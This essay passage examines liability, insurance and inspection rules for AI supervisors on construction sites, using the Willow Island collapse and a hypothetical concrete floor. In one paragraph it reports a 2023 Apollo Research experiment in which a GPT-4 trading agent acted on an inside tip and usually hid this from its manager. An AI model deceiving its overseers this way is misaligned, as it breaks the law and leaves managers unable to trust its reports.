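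Strict liability is the simplest rule for victims. Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, has proposed it for AI developers whose systems create unusual dangers, with punitive damages for risks too large to insure. Applying it to contractors who use AI supervisors, however, could discourage a safer technology. Suppose human foremen cause ten injuries to passers-by in a given amount of work, five of them through carelessness, while AI supervisors cause six. A contractor with foremen would pay only for the five careless injuries, while a contractor with AI would pay for all six.

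Employer-style liability mostly avoids this problem because it applies the same test to an AI as to a human foreman. If half of the AI's six injuries came from orders that a careful foreman would not have given, the contractor would pay for three. It also gives the contractor no reward for replacing a foreman with software. This looks like the better rule for building sites, with the product directive as a fallback for workers who can't sue their own employer.

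All of these rules provide someone who can pay, the fifth function of a signature, but only if the company still has money when the claim is made.

### What insurers now refuse to cover

Compulsory insurance would pay claims against contractors that run out of money or close. In 2020 the European Parliament asked for a law making operators of high-risk AI strictly liable and requiring them to carry insurance, with compensation of up to €2 million for a death or injury. The Commission did not propose one. France has had a similar rule for builders since 1978. They are liable for serious defects for ten years without proof of fault, and must insure against that liability. A French contractor that let an AI accept its work would still be liable and need the insurance.

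In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies, which contractors carry to cover injuries to the public. The exclusions target systems that create content such as text or images, so a policy with them may still cover injuries involving a camera that only flags missing hard hats, but may not cover those involving an AI supervisor that writes orders to the crew.

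If the sewer contractor's policy contained the broadest exclusion, the insurer could refuse the cyclist's claim and leave the contractor to pay. The labourer's family would still receive workers' compensation, which state law governs separately. The contractor might also have breached its contract with the city, since owners normally require contractors to carry liability insurance.

Engineers face a similar problem. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much wider exclusion for professional liability and directors' policies that would apply to almost any use of AI. An engineer whose policy had this exclusion could be responsible under *Duncan* for AI-drawn plans they sealed and have no insurance for them. North Carolina's licensing board asks engineers to record how they used AI, but those records would help the insurer show that the exclusion applied, which would give engineers a financial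 reason to keep poor ones. A licensing board could reduce this pressure by requiring any engineer who seals AI-assisted work to hold a policy that covers it.

### The boiler insurers

Other insurers see AI agents as a business opportunity. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that launched in 2025, combines insurance with audits against its own standard for agents, AIUC-1. The standard requires a log of everything the agent does, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*. The standard is general, so passing it would not show that an agent can tell when a trench is safe. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) calls for graded certification of agents, similar to the system used in aviation, but construction is not among the four fields it examines.

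The best precedent for this business is steam boiler insurance. In April 1865 the boilers of the steamboat Sultana exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than 1,100 people. The following year Connecticut businessmen founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. It inspected each boiler it insured, told owners what to repair, and could refuse to insure those who did not make the repairs. Because the company paid for explosions its inspectors failed to prevent, they had a reason to be strict that Florida's private providers lack.

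Insurers eventually became part of the official system for inspecting boilers. In the United States, an authorised inspector, usually an insurer's employee who holds a commission from a national board, must sign the manufacturer's report before a new boiler gets its code stamp. An insurer that inspected an AI supervisor could perform three functions of a signature by providing evidence of competence, money for victims, and some power to stop work, since few owners would let an uninsured contractor continue.

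Insurers spread good practice among their customers, but laws were needed to reach everyone else. In 1905, four decades after the company's founding, a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. Massachusetts then wrote compulsory boiler rules, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers produced a national code in 1914.

Copies of an AI model share its flaws, which makes a clean record hard to interpret and also makes AI harder to insure than boilers. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 sites, each with a one in 1,000 chance of a serious accident in a year. If the accidents are independent, the insurer expects one, and the chance of ten or more is about one in nine million. If all the sites use the same AI model and an update makes it misread delivery messages, ten accidents in a month would not be surprising. Insurers can respond by limiting how many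 customers they cover on any one model and by requiring customers to test each updated model before using it, which would be valuable even if nobody ever made a claim. They can also ask governments to share the largest losses, as the US government has done for nuclear power since 1957.

An insurer also has little reason to prevent damage that will appear after its policy ends, unless the law requires longer cover, as in France, where it must last ten years.

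### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

Insurance and liability act on companies, but in *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter propose putting duties on the software itself. Developers would design AI agents to obey a broad set of laws and to refuse users' orders to break them. They worry that an AI loyal only to its user would do things that a human employee would refuse to do for fear of prison. Under their proposal, the law could give AIs duties without giving them rights, so they would not need to be legal persons.

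US safety rules prohibit work in a trench five feet deep or more without protection against a cave-in, unless the trench is cut entirely in stable rock. If the project manager had told the AI supervisor to send the labourer down without shields, a law-following agent would have refused. Kazenelson's crew needed that kind of refusal. In the trench accident, however, nobody gave an unlawful order. The AI supervisor wrongly concluded that the shields were in place, and a law-following agent would have made the same mistake.

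The proposal would have helped only if the agent also followed the procedures required by law, such as the competent person's daily inspection. If the agent had refused to order anyone in without a record of an inspection made after the shields were installed, it would have kept the labourer out, whatever it believed about the delivery.

Developers have taken some steps in this direction. For example, OpenAI's published rules tell its models to comply with applicable laws. But this instruction does not guarantee that they will. In a 2023 experiment by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, a GPT-4 agent managing a simulated share portfolio under pressure traded on an inside tip and usually hid this from its manager. Current models are much more capable, but an agent can also break a rule just by losing track of it, as Luna, the shop agent, did in 2026. Blocking the order with a lock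 in the site software is more dependable than relying on a model to follow the rules.

Many building rules are also imprecise, calling for "adequate" support or "reasonable" precautions, and an AI that enforced its own reading of them could stop safe work. It would make sense for the agent to begin by enforcing rules that contain a number or require a record, such as the five-foot limit and the daily inspection, and refer the rest to a person. A wrong refusal at the trench costs an hour of a crew's wages, which is much less serious than a wrong order that could kill someone.

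A contractor in a hurry might buy an agent that refuses less. Owners or regulators would therefore have to require the refusals in every agent that directs a crew, and bar suppliers from selling a setting that turns the refusals off. A site master with the same protection as a ship's master could override a mistaken refusal after logging a reason.

This proposal provides the power to refuse, the third function of a signature, more directly than the other proposals do. It does not make the AI punishable. O'Keefe and his co-authors rely on design to do for AI what fear of punishment does for people, so if the design fails, victims still need a company or an insurer to pay them.

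## One concrete floor built under an AI supervisor

Unlike the sewer trench, which needed one check before anybody climbed in, a concrete floor needs a series of checks, and US rules assign them to different parties. Suppose a contractor is building the fourth floor of an apartment block in February, and an AI supervisor plans the work, instructs the crew and monitors the cameras and sensors. The crew pours the concrete into formwork, a temporary mould of plywood panels standing on props called shores, and removes the formwork once the floor can hold itself up.

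Two sets of rules cover the job. Chapter 17 of the International Building Code, the model code that US cities adapt, deals with special inspections and mainly protects the people who will live in the building. OSHA's concrete rules, chiefly 29 CFR 1926.703, protect the crew.

| Step | Party the rules name | Must it be a human being? |
|---|---|---|
| Structural drawings | A licensed engineer | Yes |
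| Formwork design | Usually nobody, but a "qualified designer" for stacked shores | Unspecified |
| Reinforcement check | A special inspector from an approved agency, then the city's inspector | The inspectors, yes. The agency may be a company |
| Pour | The special inspector watches and the employer runs the work | The inspector, yes. The employer may be a company |
| Strength test | An approved agency tests and the special inspector verifies | The inspector, yes. The agency may be a company |
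| Removal of formwork | The employer | No, it may be a company |
| Acceptance | The inspector or agency signs a final report, and the building official issues the certificate of occupancy | The official, yes. The report may come from a company |

### Where the rules leave room for software

Formwork design has the biggest gap. Under OSHA's *Requirements for cast-in-place concrete*, formwork must carry any load the employer could reasonably anticipate, and the drawings must be on site. The rule specifies who must design the shoring only for stacked single-post shores, which an engineer must also inspect. It requires an inspection of all shores just before, during and just after the pour, but doesn't specify who must do it. An AI could design ordinary formwork and watch the shores through cameras without breaking this rule, though some states may require an engineer.

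Under the code's list of concrete inspections, as adopted by the Georgia Department of Community Affairs, the special inspector checks the formwork's shape, location and dimensions. These checks show whether the floor will be the right size, but not whether the props will hold.

The reinforcement check leaves less room for an AI inspector. Under the City of Bellevue's *International Building Code Section 1704.2 amended*, the owner or an agent "other than the contractor" hires the approved agency. The agency then sends an inspector, whom ICC's *Approved third party inspection agencies*, a proposed code change, defines as "a qualified person" approved by the building official. ICC's *Special Inspection Agreement*, a model form, plainly describes a human being, since it has inspectors submit their qualifications, face personal interviews and display identification on site, though a lawyer might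 argue that "person" in the proposed definition includes a company.

Elsewhere, the code explicitly names companies in provisions that apply to them. An approved fabricator, such as a steel shop, can be a "person, firm, or corporation", according to Froehling & Robertson's *The Steel Fabrication Shop and Special Inspections Conundrum* (2026). The building official approves the shop after reviewing its written procedures, and an outside agency audits it periodically. According to ICC, the shop can then work without a special inspector and certify its own products.

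This is a likely route for AI inspection. A building official could use the same conditions to approve a company that runs an AI checker. The comparison is weaker for a floor because an auditor can measure a steel beam after it leaves the shop but can't measure reinforcement after the pour. The audits would have to happen while the reinforcement was still visible.

The present system also relies on sampling. According to Froehling & Robertson's *Speaking in Code* (2020), the special inspector checks reinforcement only periodically, so nobody has to watch the crew tie every bar. An AI with good cameras could look at every bar and tell the inspector where to check more closely.

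The crew's safety depends most on the last check before the props come out, when somebody decides whether the concrete is strong enough. In 1978 a contractor in West Virginia had nobody to make that decision.

### Willow Island

On 27 April 1978, workers were building a 430-foot cooling tower at a power station in Willow Island. On most working days they added a five-foot-high ring of concrete. Their scaffold and the cranes that lifted materials hung mainly from the last ring they had poured. Shortly after 10 a.m., while a crane was pulling up a bucket of concrete, the newest ring gave way and peeled off the top of the tower. All 51 workers on the scaffold died.

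The concrete that broke first was about 20 hours old. The National Bureau of Standards' *Investigation of Construction Failure of Reinforced Concrete Cooling Tower at Willow Island* (1982) estimates its strength at 220 pounds per square inch (psi). The estimate is based on test cylinders of the same concrete, which had reached 283 psi at 24 hours. It assumes that the concrete gained no strength for six hours and then hardened at a steady rate (283 × 14/18 = 220).

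Lew and Fattal (1980) calculated in *Analysis of Construction Conditions Affecting the Structural Response of the Cooling Tower* that the ring would start to crush if its strength was about 1,000 psi or less. A safety factor of two would have required 4,000 psi.

A compression test that morning would have shown that the concrete was far too weak, but the crew loosened the forms at about 5:30 every working morning. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's case study *Partial Collapse of the Willow Island Cooling Tower* (2011), a state commission found that nobody on the job was responsible for deciding whether to go ahead or give the concrete more time. A laboratory tested the concrete, but not necessarily before the crew moved the forms, and its contract did not seem to let it stop the work.

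The routine had worked until the contractor's crew moved the ground anchor of a cable that guided the buckets, ten days before the collapse. The move made each bucket pull harder on the rim of the tower. The next two rings happened to get five days and two days before the crew poured on top of them. The ring that broke was the first since the move to get less than one day. Lew and Fattal found that it would probably have held, even with its weak concrete, if the anchor had stayed where it was.

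A consultant hired by the general contractor rejected the finding about weak concrete and blamed misuse of the scaffold and a lack of technical supervision, according to a 2008 newspaper article reprinted in US Deadly Events' *1978 — Apr 27, Scaffold Collapse, Monongahela Power Co., Willow Island, WV*. The consultant had a client to protect, but its point about supervision agrees with the commission's. OSHA's area director thought that some missing bolts would probably have prevented the collapse if they had been in place, but Lew and Fattal had calculated that the ring would have failed even with them.

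OSHA cited the contractors for ten wilful and ten serious violations, including failure to test the concrete. It proposed fines of $108,300 and settled for $85,500, or about $1,700 for each worker who died. A federal grand jury heard evidence but returned no indictments, according to West Virginia Public Broadcasting's *April 27, 1978*.

### The rule that followed

OSHA later tightened its concrete rules. Forms must now stay in place until "the employer determines" that the concrete can support itself and any load on it. The employer can base this decision on a standard strength test or on the crew having met a condition in the plans. If that condition is only a number of days, the contractor can still comply by waiting that long.

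The employer is usually a company, so the federal rule doesn't put a particular person in charge of the decision, but other rules do. A US Army Corps of Engineers manual, as quoted by the training site OSHAcademy, leaves the decision to "the individual responsible for forming and/or shoring". New York City's *Concrete Safety Manager Inspections Checklist* has a safety manager confirm, before the crew strips the forms, that someone has evaluated and accepted the concrete's strength.

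The building code adds a second check by requiring the special inspector to verify a floor's strength before the forms and shores come out. But according to ICC's manual, a special inspector has no authority to stop work. The inspector can tell the contractor, the engineer and the building official, and the official can issue a stop-work order as a last resort. The laboratory at Willow Island was in much the same position.

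### Measuring strength by temperature

Concrete hardens through a chemical reaction between cement and water, which runs faster in warm weather. Its age is therefore a poor guide to its strength. Engineers use a quantity called maturity, which adds up temperature over time:

M = Σ (T − T₀) × Δt

T is the concrete's average temperature during each interval Δt, and T₀ is the temperature at which hardening is assumed to stop. With T₀ at 0 °C, a floor that stays at 20 °C for 24 hours reaches 20 × 24 = 480 degree-hours. A floor of the same age that stays at 5 °C reaches only 120, and needs four days to get to 480.

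A laboratory estimates concrete's strength from its maturity by crushing cylinders of the same mix at several ages and plotting their strength against their maturity. The Bureau did this for Willow Island, and the curve also gave a strength of about 220 psi.

An AI supervisor with sensors in the floor can repeat this calculation every few minutes for each part of the slab and use the weather forecast to predict when the floor will be ready. It will do this better than a foreman, but the answer depends on three things the sensors can't supply.

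One is the value of T₀. Some engineers have used −10 °C, which gives the warm floor 720 degree-hours and the cold one 360. The cold floor then appears half as mature as the warm one instead of a quarter as mature. If −10 °C is wrong for the mix, the AI will release cold floors too early.

The cement can also vary. The Bureau compared two samples from the Willow Island supplier, collected about five weeks apart, and mortar made with one was 27 percent stronger after three days. A strength curve based on the stronger cement would overstate the strength of a floor made with the weaker one, and the temperature readings might look normal. So the contractor should still crush a few cylinders of the floor's own concrete.

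The AI also needs to know how much strength is enough, which depends on the load. *Concrete and Masonry Construction* reproduces an OSHA rule that bars construction loads on a structure until the employer has determined, with information from "a person who is qualified in structural design", that the structure can support them. A system that runs the whole site has an advantage here because it also schedules the loads. If it schedules a delivery of bricks to the fourth floor on Thursday, it can compare their weight with the engineer's limit and the floor's predicted strength, and move the delivery if necessary. At Willow Island, nobody compared the new cable position with the age of the concrete.

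### A sensor in the wrong place

Suppose the engineer requires 1,440 degree-hours before the crew removes the shores, which would take three days at 20 °C. The crew ties the only sensor to the steel next to a heated stairwell, where the concrete averages 20 °C. The open north edge averages 10 °C. After 72 hours the AI reports 1,440, but the edge has only 720 and needs three more days. The crew removes the shores, and the edge breaks and kills a worker.

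The cylinders at Willow Island had a similar fault. The crew left them at the foot of the tower, where conditions differed from those at the top. The Bureau thought the ring's real strength might have been as low as 200 psi.

Under the federal rule, the employer is responsible for the floor because the employer made the determination. A contractor could reply that it relied on a standard test, but the rule requires the concrete to be "properly tested", and a reading from the warmest corner hardly meets that requirement. If a subcontractor's crew removed the shores, OSHA could cite the subcontractor as the crew's employer, and perhaps the main contractor because it controlled the site.

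The special inspector would also be in trouble for copying the number from a screen without asking where the sensor was. The engineer's position would depend on whether the drawings showed where the sensors should go. The worker's family, like the labourer's in the trench accident, would probably have to seek damages from the AI's supplier. They could argue that a safe product would not release a whole floor based on one sensor.

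A human check could prevent this, but only before the pour, because crews tie these sensors to the reinforcing bars and the concrete buries them. The special inspector is already there to check the steel, and could compare each sensor's position with the engineer's plan in a few minutes and sign for it.

The AI should then keep the hold point closed until the coldest sensor, not the average, reaches the engineer's figure and the cylinder test results agree. It can't lock a plywood panel as it could lock a swing stage's motors. It can only withhold the work order and alert the site manager if a camera shows someone removing a shore. So a person with authority over the crew has to look at the floor, check what will stand on it, and then release it.

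A contractor that builds the parts of a structure that resist wind or earthquakes must identify in writing the people who control the quality of the work, with their qualifications and positions. ICC's manual already contains a form for this, which could also name the person who releases each floor. The special inspector should be able to veto the release, which would require a change to the code.

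### The cases side by side

The last column of the table lists which function of a signature was missing or weak in each case, and who could supply it.

| Case | Who approved | What failed | Who was sanctioned | Who paid | Weak function, and who could supply it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willow Island, 1978 | Nobody released the concrete | Day-old concrete | Construction companies | The companies, in fines | Power to stop: AI, company or human |
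| Hyatt Regency, 1981 | Gillum, by his seal | Walkway joint | Two engineers and their firm, who lost their licences | The owner and insurers, in settlements | Knowledge of the joint: AI or human |
| L'Ambiance Plaza, 1987 | No court decided | Floors during lifting | Texstar, which admitted no fault | Companies, in a mediated settlement | Punishment: company or human |
| Toronto swing stage, 2009 | The project manager, by letting the crew board | Overloaded stage | The manager, Metron, the supplier and two directors | The companies and directors, in fines | Power to stop: AI, company or human |
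| Grenfell Tower, 2017 | The council's inspectors | Combustible cladding | Nobody, by the inquiry, which had no power to punish | Companies and public bodies, in a settlement | Competence: a trained human, or an AI with the test results |
| Tempe crash, 2018 | Uber, which put the car on the road | Software and the driver's attention | The driver | Uber, in a settlement | Knowledge of the road: AI or human |
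| Miami footbridge, 2018 | The engineer of record and an outside reviewer | Concrete joint | FIGG, barred from federal projects | Insurers | Power to stop: AI, company or human |
| Utah prescription renewals, from 2025 | Software, under a physician's name | No harm reported | Nobody | The company's insurer, if a patient wins a claim | Loss of a licence to practise: only a human |

Whether someone can be held responsible for work they don't control can depend on which law applies. Missouri punished Gillum under a licensing law over a change by a fabricator whose staff he could not direct, while the Seventh Circuit cleared CH2M Hill under a workplace-safety law because the company could not stop the work. On the February floor, a licensing board might discipline an engineer who sealed the sensor plan and never checked that the crew had followed it. OSHA might have no case against a supplier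 whose software gave the wrong reading but could not stop the work.

Regulators also disagree about whether an inspector has to be on site. Federal bridge rules require it, but Florida's building law doesn't. For the floor, it makes sense to require a visit to check the steel and the sensors, because nobody can see them once the concrete is poured. The inspector can read the temperatures from an office.

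Jurisdictions disagree most sharply over whom to punish. Arizona convicted the driver but did not punish Uber, Britain will mostly hold the company responsible, and Ontario punished both the manager and the company. Ontario's approach fits the concrete floor best, because a contractor that buys one sensor for a whole floor and a manager who releases the floor without looking at it have made separate mistakes. Punishing only one of them would leave the other free to do it again.

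Utah's promise not to discipline a physician over a prescription renewal they never saw would be a poor model for the concrete floor, because if the crew removes the shores too early, there may be no time to put them back.
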